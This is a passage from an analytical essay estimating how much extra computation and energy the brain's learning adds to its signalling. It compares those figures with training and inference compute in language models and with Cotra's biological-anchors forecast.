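Another error is to add learning to a figure that already includes it. Sarpeshkar's 50 FLOPs include learning, and so apparently does Marblestone's overall best guess of 10 to 100, since he compares its high end with Sarpeshkar's estimate. Adding Richards's ten FLOPs to either figure would probably count learning twice.

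### How much energy learning uses

One possible check on these estimates is the brain's energy use, which is easier to measure than its computation. In Carlsmith's summary of Lennie (2003), the cortex spends 28% of its energy on maintaining the resting voltages of neurons, 13% on pumping ions back after spikes and 13% on the spikes themselves. Ordinary signalling therefore takes 54%, leaving less than half for learning and everything else. If compute were proportional to energy, adding learning would less than double the total.

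Carlsmith calls this inference very naive, and the limit depends on what counts as signalling. If all of the remaining 46% went to learning, the factor would be 1.85. But 10% of the cortex's energy maintains the resting voltages of glia, and excluding it lowers the factor to 1.67. Neurons also have to maintain their resting voltages even when they are silent. If that energy didn't count as signalling, only the 26% that goes on spikes and their aftermath would, and the factor could be as high as 2.4.

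Karbowski (2019), in *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory*, estimated the energy for plasticity directly by adding up the molecular processes at a typical excitatory synapse in a rat's brain. The unit is ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. The total was 4.0% to 11.2% of the energy for fast excitatory transmission, and nearly all of it came from one process:

| Process at one synapse | ATP molecules per minute |
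|---|---|
| Attaching phosphate groups to proteins, which activates them | 310,000–910,000 |
| Rebuilding the synapse's internal scaffolding | 8,100 |
| Pumping out calcium | 6,000 |
| Replacing proteins | 3,700 |
| Recycling the transmitter that triggers plasticity | 1,600 |
| Fast excitatory transmission, for comparison | 8,400,000 |

The least certain part of the estimate is the speed of the main process, in which proteins gain phosphate groups when a synapse is active. Karbowski found almost no data on this rate for most of these proteins, and so used a middling value for one well-studied enzyme, about 300 per minute at each active site. Measurements for that enzyme range from 60 to 600 per minute. Using those extremes with Karbowski's other assumptions would widen the result to between about 1% and 22%.

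At the middle rate, plasticity would use more energy than transmission only if more than half of the proteins in the dense machinery on the receiving side of the synapse were highly active, and Karbowski assumes about 10%. If all of them were active at every site, plasticity would use nearly twice as much energy as transmission, and the learning factor measured in energy would be just under 3. The more realistic estimates put it at 1.04 to 1.11.

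Learning can still use enough energy to matter to an animal. In 2005, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki trained fruit flies to form long-term memories, then deprived them of food and water. The trained flies died sooner than flies that had not formed such memories. Forming a more fragile kind of memory, which doesn't require new proteins, had no detectable effect on survival. In 2013, Pierre-Yves Plaçais and Thomas Preat reported that starving flies stop forming one kind of long-term memory, and that making them form it anyway shortened their lives.

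These experiments show that forming lasting memories uses energy, but not how large a share of the brain's energy it uses. A starving fly has so little energy left that using slightly more could kill it. Some of the extra energy may also be used outside the synapses, since training could change the fly's behaviour or the metabolism of the rest of its body.

In 2020, Ho Ling Li and Mark van Rossum studied how a brain could use less energy for learning. They assumed that lasting weight changes use energy in proportion to their size, and found that simple learning rules waste a lot of it because many changes later cancel out. Their solution, synaptic caching, first stores changes in a temporary form that uses little energy and makes them permanent only once they have built up. This saved a lot of energy in simulations and worked with any learning rule, including backpropagation.

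Synaptic caching also shows that energy use and compute can move in opposite directions. It lowers the brain's energy use but slightly raises the number of operations, because the program still has to compute every small change and must also keep a second number for each synapse and compare it with a threshold.

Learning may even reduce the energy the brain uses later. In *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency*, Tonielli, Lupo and colleagues (2026) simulated a two-layer spiking network that learned to classify images from three examples of each type. The network then spent 2,000 seconds in a state like deep sleep, replaying what it had learned while its synapses kept changing. Afterwards it classified images more accurately, fired less and used less power, as estimated in units of ATP. Power use fell considerably more when connections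 between the layers could change as well as those within the cortical layer.

This is a small simulation, and its power estimate covers baseline activity, maintaining synapses, spikes and transmission, with no separate item for changing the weights. But it raises a problem with measuring the energy used in learning by comparing a brain's energy use before and after. If learning reduces the energy needed for later signalling, the comparison would underestimate the energy that learning took, and could even give a negative figure.

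### Why little energy can still mean many operations

The brain spends much of its energy moving charged atoms back across membranes. This energy use depends on how many atoms have to move, while the number of FLOPs depends on how complicated the result is to calculate. Karbowski estimates that transmission uses 140,000 ATP molecules each time a synapse responds, but the simplest model reproduces the effect on the receiving neuron with one addition.

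Plasticity could require much more compute than signalling while using much less energy. At Karbowski's lower figure, a synapse attaches about 5,200 phosphate groups per second, using one ATP molecule for each. A program that used one FLOP for each of these events would need 5e17 FLOP/s for 1e14 synapses, about 5,000 times as much as signalling in the reference case. Plasticity would still use only about 4% as much energy as transmission.

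Such a detailed program is probably unnecessary, since many of these events may only help to maintain a weight. But we can't tell this from the energy figures, because they would be the same whether the 5,200 events amounted to one simple update or to a complicated calculation in which each event mattered.

Physical processes can also do with very little energy what takes a computer many steps. Carlsmith quotes an example from Sarpeshkar: an analogue circuit can add two 8-bit numbers on a single wire, because currents add up when they meet. If molecules in a synapse combine signals in a similar way, simulating them could take a lot of computation even though they use very little energy.

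Energy use may still set a loose upper limit on the compute for learning. Carlsmith expects the brain to use at least one ATP molecule for every FLOP that a model of it would need. If that is right, Karbowski's range would limit learning in the reference case to about 1.6e18 FLOP/s. That would rule out Konrad Kording's high-end figure of 1e20 if most of it were for learning. It would still allow the 2e17 FLOP/s needed to update every synapse each millisecond, which is 2,000 times the compute for signalling.

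## Comparing the brain's learning cost with training and inference in machine learning

Training an AI model takes far more compute than using it once, mostly because training involves many examples. A FLOP/s estimate for the brain covers only one second of experience at a time, so the large gap between training and using a model doesn't imply that learning accounts for most of the brain's compute.

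### The per-example gap and the total gap

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual count of the arithmetic. For each token, a forward pass takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter (a number that training adjusts, usually a weight), and the backward pass takes about twice as many. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token, 3 times as many as the forward pass alone, which is the same ratio as for a single layer.

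Developers of the strongest models rarely publish the figures needed to apply this, but Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is a useful comparison:

| | GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.75e11 | 4.05e11 |
| Training tokens | 3e11 | 1.56e13 |
| FLOPs to process one token | 3.5e11 | 8.1e11 |
| FLOPs to learn from one token | 1.05e12 | 2.4e12 |
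| FLOPs for the whole training run | 3.15e23 | 3.8e25 |
| Whole run ÷ processing one token | 9e11 | 4.7e13 |

The calculated total for GPT-3 agrees with the 3.14e23 that Dewey (2021) uses in *Fermi estimate of future training runs*.

For both models, learning from a token takes 3 times as much compute as processing it. This is the per-example gap. The total gap, between the whole training run and a single use, depends mostly on the amount of training data. Training Llama took as much compute as processing 47 trillion tokens, or writing about 94 billion answers of 500 tokens each.

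Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 1e10 FLOPs to classify a picture and took about 1e19 to train, a billion times as many. The backward pass accounts for a factor of only 3. The rest comes from showing the network pictures roughly 300 million times, with many repeats.

Signalling in the brain corresponds to the forward pass, and plasticity corresponds to the extra compute that training takes per example. A lifetime of experience corresponds to the extra compute that training takes in total. If each experience lasts a second, 30 years contain about a billion of them. If learning also triples the compute per second, a lifetime takes about 3 billion times as much compute as one second with fixed weights. An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s should include the factor of 3 but not the factor of a billion, because FLOP/s measures compute per second.

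### Training that consists mostly of forward passes

The 3-to-1 ratio assumes that the training examples already exist. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce its own by attempting tasks, and it learns from a score. Generating an attempt takes 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes another 6, which include a second forward pass. Forward passes then make up half of the compute, compared with a third when the examples already exist. If the model makes ten attempts at a task and learns from only one, forward passes make up about 85%.

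Game-playing systems can use far more compute to play than to learn from their games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games of Go against itself, and ran 1,600 steps of search before each move. At around 200 moves a game, that is about 1.6 trillion search steps, most of which needed a forward pass. Updating the network used about 1.4 billion positions, each of which needed a forward and a backward pass. Playing therefore took more than 99% of the compute.

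This doesn't suggest a learning factor in the hundreds for the brain. A person who practises Go also spends most of the time playing, and the signalling estimate already covers the spikes involved. Reinforcement learning systems often repeat the forward pass on an attempt before learning from it. The brain may avoid this step because a synapse can keep a trace of the activity that produced the move.

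### The compute of a lifetime

Thirty years is about 9.5e8 seconds, which estimators usually round to 1e9. Multiplying by the brain's FLOP/s gives the compute of a lifetime:

| FLOP/s for signalling | Fixed weights | Learning factor 2 | Learning factor 3 | Learning factor 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e14 (reference case) | 1e23 | 2e23 | 3e23 | 1.1e24 |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | 2e24 | 3e24 | 1.1e25 |

The factor of 11, which comes from counting 10 FLOPs of learning per spike, applies to the lower row only if that row also counts one FLOP per spike for signalling. It could do so by assuming 1e15 synapses instead of 1e14, for example. Carlsmith's figure of 1e15 FLOP/s is meant to be enough for every task the brain can do, including learning, so a lifetime estimate based on it is 1e24 FLOP, with no added learning factor.

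The choice of 30 years affects the estimate about as much as the smaller learning factors do. A five-year-old who speaks fluently has lived for about 1.6e8 seconds, which amounts to 1.6e22 FLOPs in the reference case with fixed weights.

The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5e26 FLOPs. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest runs in late 2026 would use around 5e27 FLOPs, though this is an extrapolation and not a published figure.

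Grok 4's training took about 500 times the compute of a human brain running for a lifetime at 1e15 FLOP/s, or about 45 times if learning multiplies the brain's compute by 11. In the reference case, a model that updated every synapse each millisecond would need about 2e26 FLOPs over a lifetime, which is less than Grok 4's training. Training Grok 4 therefore took more compute even when the brain's learning is included, unless that learning takes much more compute than it would under the common learning rules.

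*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) equates GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens with about 100 lifetimes of reading, or 3 tokens a second. At that rate, Llama's training data would take about 5,200 lifetimes to read, but its training compute equalled only 38 lifetimes of a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s. Llama therefore used less than a hundredth as much compute per second of experience as such a brain would. If the brain learns more from each experience by computing more, some of that extra computation could be plasticity, but richer signalling would explain it equally well.

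### Counting learning twice in a forecast

Cotra wrote the report for Open Philanthropy to forecast when it would become affordable to train transformative AI, defined as AI with enough impact to speed up economic growth about tenfold. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of the method, describes its central question as how much it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do. The forecast uses the brain's FLOP/s in two ways, and that figure should include plasticity in only one of them.

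In the hypotheses to which Cotra gives the most weight, the brain sets the size of the model. The formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, which is a second at human speed. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples the model needs. H is the horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds the model has to act before feedback shows whether it did well. Cotra centres F on 1e16, ten times the central estimate for the brain, and sets P at about a thirtieth of F.

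Cotra describes F as inference compute. If the brain estimate behind it includes plasticity, the model will be too large, because gradient descent will do the learning and the formula covers training separately. A larger model also needs more data, so the error in training compute is larger than the error in F. Cotra points out that a tenfold change in F changes training compute by a factor of about 100. With the exponent of 0.8 in one of Cotra's worked examples, the factor is closer to 63.

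The formula has no separate term for the backward pass, which offsets part of the error. Suppose the true training cost is 3 times the forward passes of a model sized from signalling alone. The table compares the formula's result with that cost:

| Learning factor included in the brain figure | Training FLOP compared with a figure for signalling alone | Training FLOP compared with the true cost |
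|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed weights) | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| 11 | 75 | 25 |

A learning factor of 2 would thus nearly cancel the missing backward pass by accident. A factor of 11 would make the forecast 25 times too high, or 75 times too high if the forecaster also added the backward pass.

It's unclear how far Cotra makes this mistake. Cotra's central brain estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s matches Carlsmith's, which includes compute for learning, and Cotra's discussion of the hypotheses doesn't separate plasticity from signalling. But Cotra also estimates 1e12 FLOP/s for a mouse with 1e12 synapses, which is consistent with one FLOP per synapse per second and no extra compute for learning.

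F should include plasticity in one important case, when the deployed model has to learn during its forward passes, as the brain does through plasticity. Cotra thinks a transformative model would probably have to pick up new skills as efficiently as a person does, and that gradient descent is too inefficient for this. Training would instead have to produce a model with its own internal method of learning, an approach called meta-learning. Gradient descent would discover this method, and the deployed model would use it to learn skills. Including plasticity in F counts the same learning twice only if gradient descent teaches the skills themselves.

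Dewey's estimate is open to a similar mistake. Dewey takes Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s and asks how large a model would have to be to do one second of the brain's computation in a single forward pass. At 10 FLOPs per parameter, it would need 1e12 to 1e16 parameters, which Dewey roughly doubles to allow for efficient training. Most long-term plasticity makes no difference to a task that lasts a second, so the brain estimate could leave it out here. Under Dewey's assumptions about data, overstating the brain estimate by a factor of 3 would raise the training compute by a factor of 5 to 9. This matters less than it might seem to, because Dewey presents the result as an upper bound.

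### The lifetime anchor

Cotra also considers the lifetime anchor hypothesis, which starts from the compute a brain uses while growing up, or 1e24 FLOPs at 1e15 FLOP/s. For this anchor, the FLOP/s figure has to include plasticity, because a brain with fixed synaptic weights would learn nothing. If the 1e15 covered only signalling, the anchor would be too low by the full factor that learning adds to the brain's compute.

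Cotra uses the same brain estimate for the lifetime anchor and for the size of the model. The estimate can't be right for both unless learning is negligible or the model has to learn during its forward passes. But a factor of 2 or 3 makes little difference to the forecast, because Cotra multiplies the lifetime figure by about 1,000 to allow for the inefficiency of current methods, and the central estimates for the other brain-sized hypotheses run from 1e31 to 1e38 depending on the horizon length.

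Byrnes, in *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, argues that multiplying by 1,000 involves a different kind of double counting, because Carlsmith's estimate already allows for human inefficiency when it translates neurons into FLOPs. At 5e9 FLOPs per joule, a computer doing 1e15 FLOP/s draws 200 kilowatts, compared with about 20 watts for the brain, so human engineering is already 10,000 times less efficient in this estimate. Byrnes argues that it makes no sense to multiply by another 1,000 on the grounds that human artefacts tend to be less efficient than biological ones, which would give 200 megawatts.

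This is a good objection to Cotra's comparison of human artefacts with natural ones, but it doesn't answer the argument from data. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, needed about 10,000 lifetimes of play, and Carlsmith's estimate doesn't account for that. Byrnes replies that a program using the brain's learning algorithm would need about as much experience as the brain. This follows from Byrnes's openly stated assumption, made for the sake of argument, that people will work out an algorithm fundamentally different from today's deep learning.

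On that assumption, Byrnes expects the multiplier to be well below 1. Suppose 30 neurons produce a rhythm by passing a wave of activity around a loop. Simulating every neuron and connection would take a lot of arithmetic, but one line of code that computes a sine wave could produce the same rhythm. Plasticity could likewise take much less computation to reproduce than to simulate in detail, if much of its machinery only maintains a weight.

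### Evolution or a lifetime

The lifetime anchor assumes that the brain is trained within a lifetime. The main alternative is that evolution did the training and a newborn brain is already the trained model. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that the compute used to "train" the brain has no single obvious meaning, so Cotra considers several.

Cotra's estimate for evolution assumes about 1e21 animals alive at a time, each with a nervous system that, like a tiny worm's, does about 1e4 FLOP/s. Over 1e16 seconds, that comes to 1e41 FLOPs, or 1e17 times the lifetime estimate. A learning factor of 3 or 11 is negligible at this scale. Whether a lifetime or evolution counts as training still matters to the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, because plasticity is like the backward pass if a lifetime is the training, but is part of running the finished model, and belongs in its inference compute,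 if evolution was the training.

The best reason to count evolution is that people learn from so little experience. Professional StarCraft players typically train for a few years, while AlphaStar needed hundreds of thousands of years of experience. Cotra suggests that natural selection spent hundreds of millions of generations improving animals' ability to learn, and that babies may start with expectations about faces, language and the physical world. A model that starts from random weights has to acquire all of this during training.

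Byrnes rejects the comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, and proposes a different set of parallels:

| In people | In machine learning |
|---|---|
| Genome | Code for training and running the model |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained model |

The table has no row for evolution because engineers fill that role when they write the code. Byrnes also argues that people have always designed learning algorithms by hand. Automated search works well for programs that are complicated but quick to run, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms can take weeks to run but rest on fairly simple principles.

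The size of the genome supports Byrnes. Dewey points out that its 7.5e8 bytes could not hold separate settings for 1e14 synapses. At 4.7 bits each, the synapses would need nearly 80,000 times as much information as the genome contains. Most of the brain's weights must therefore depend on development and experience. Pope adds in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training because nearly everything an animal learns disappears when it dies. Gradient descent keeps its weight changes from one step to the next.

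These arguments show that a lifetime is the closer match for the setting of weights, but evolution's contribution may still have taken a lot of compute and may be hard for engineers to replace. Cotra prefers intermediate hypotheses, in which training has to find an efficient way of learning but needs much less compute than evolution did. Cotra suggests that researchers could improve on natural selection by, for example, using smaller populations or less noisy measures of success.

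*A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* argues against treating the evolution figure as an upper bound, because it covers the animals' brains but not the world they lived in, which a computer rerunning evolution would also have to simulate. The lifetime anchor avoids most of this problem if the model can learn from existing text and video.

### Learning while acting

The parallel with training and inference is weakest for an adult brain, which keeps learning while it acts. Byrnes describes a system that works on a question for ten seconds and needs what it learns in the first five to do the rest. People work this way, but GPT-3 does not change its weights while it answers. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that most current AI systems also keep nothing between conversations unless they save notes.

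A model with fixed weights can still learn a task from examples in its input, which is called in-context learning. At each layer, the model computes and stores two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. To process a later token, it compares that token's query with the stored keys and combines the values whose keys match best.

Storing a memory as keys and values takes almost no extra arithmetic, because the model computes them anyway. Using the memories takes much more. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a forward pass takes 2N FLOPs per token for N parameters, plus 2 × (number of layers) × (context length) × (model width). Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so with 128,000 tokens of context the second term is about 5e11 FLOPs per token, two-thirds as much as the 8.1e11 for the weights.

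A lifetime at 3 tokens a second is about 3 billion tokens. With all of them in context, each new token would take about 1.2e16 FLOPs, roughly 15,000 times the compute used for the weights. The brain doesn't work like this, since remembering a longer life doesn't require thousands of times as much signalling. McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026) argue in *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention* that models with a fixed hardware budget will need forms of attention that store context in something like weights.

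### Writing to memory and reading from it

Linear attention is one way to keep the memory at a fixed size. Instead of storing every key and value, a layer keeps one matrix S and adds each new memory to it. These entries are called fast weights because they change with every token, while training sets the model's other weights and then leaves them alone. The layer does two things for each token:

- Write: S ← S + vkᵀ, where k is the key and v is the value
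- Read: output = Sq, where q is the query

Suppose S starts at zero, the key is (1, 0) and the value is (3, 5). Writing this pair to S puts 3 and 5 in its first column. A later query of (1, 0) multiplies that column by 1 and returns (3, 5), while a query of (0, 1) returns (0, 0).

Writing to S and reading from it each take one multiplication and one addition per entry. Compared with a fixed-weight version of this memory that only reads, the learning factor is 2. The writing rule is also very close to a Hebbian one, since each entry changes by the product of the activity on its two sides.

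Simple addition causes trouble when two memories have similar keys, because their values pile up. Many newer designs use the delta rule, which first reads what S already returns for the key and then writes only the difference from the correct value:

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

Here β sets the size of the correction. The extra read takes another 2 FLOPs per entry, which brings the total to 6 and the learning factor to 3. This factor matches that of backpropagation because the delta rule is one step of gradient descent on the squared error of the memory.

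For the model as a whole, the learning factor is much closer to 1. A typical layer with a width of 4,096 has about 200 million ordinary weights. If its memory consists of 32 matrices of 128 by 128, it has only about 520,000 fast weights. Writing to them takes about 1 million FLOPs per token, compared with 400 million for using the ordinary weights, so it adds about 0.3%. The brain might similarly have a few synapses that change quickly and many that hardly change. But if most synapses are plastic, the factor of 2 or 3 applies to most of the signalling.

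### Test-time training and continual learning

Researchers have also tried updating a model's ordinary weights during use. In test-time training, the model predicts each token of its input text and updates its weights from the errors. If every weight is updated, reading a document takes 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token instead of 2. If only the last quarter of the layers are updated, the backward pass only has to cover those layers, and reading takes about 3 FLOPs per parameter for each token, or 1.5 times as much as with fixed weights. Answering questions afterwards takes the usual 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token.

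In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Arnuv Tandon and colleagues tested models with 3 billion parameters that could attend only to recent tokens and stored older context in their weights. As the context grew, these models improved as much as models that could attend to the whole context. With 128,000 tokens of context, they ran 2.7 times as fast as the full-attention models.

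Learning made the model faster overall because it replaced attention over a long text. The comparison therefore doesn't measure a learning factor, which would require comparing the learning model with one that has the same short attention but fixed weights. But it shows that more compute per update can reduce total compute if the updates save the system from reprocessing earlier input. The brain may benefit similarly from plasticity. For example, someone who has learned a colleague's name doesn't have to go back over the conversation where they heard it.

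Learning in the weights has other drawbacks when many people share a model. With 2 bytes per parameter, a personal copy of Llama 3.1 405B would take up about 810 gigabytes. A chip can fetch a fixed, shared weight once and use it for many users at the same time, but personal weights would prevent this. A brain has only one user, so changing its weights causes neither problem. Simple updates also often damage abilities the model already had, as in catastrophic forgetting.

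Adapters can reduce the storage by leaving a large weight matrix unchanged and adding the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter with 8 columns in one matrix and 8 rows in the other needs about 65,000 numbers instead of 17 million. In February 2026, the company Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and produces an adapter for it. Most of the training compute goes into the second network beforehand, and adding a new document takes no gradient descent.

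Researchers disagree about whether a model needs to change its weights to learn something really new. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes imagines a model trained on data with no linear algebra, then given several textbooks on the subject in its context. Byrnes predicts it could not go beyond the textbooks, because it would have to make sense of the whole subject again in every forward pass, with a limited number of layers, while a student builds each idea on earlier ones over weeks of changes in the brain. Byrnes doesn't think notes would help, or that adapters like Sakana's count as real continual learning.

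Another participant replies that the stored keys and values can do the same job as updated weights. A model could write an explanation suited to its own early layers, then read it back and build on it, so the number of layers wouldn't limit the whole chain of reasoning. This seems possible in principle, and reinforcement learning could teach a model to do it. Nobody in the discussion had run the linear algebra experiment, so they still disagree about what it would show.

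People in the AI industry also disagree about how hard continual learning will be to achieve. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saw its absence as a major obstacle in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it might be easier than it looked, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. If deployed models start learning continually, their inference compute will have to include the compute used for learning, and it should then be compared with an estimate of the brain's compute that includes plasticity.
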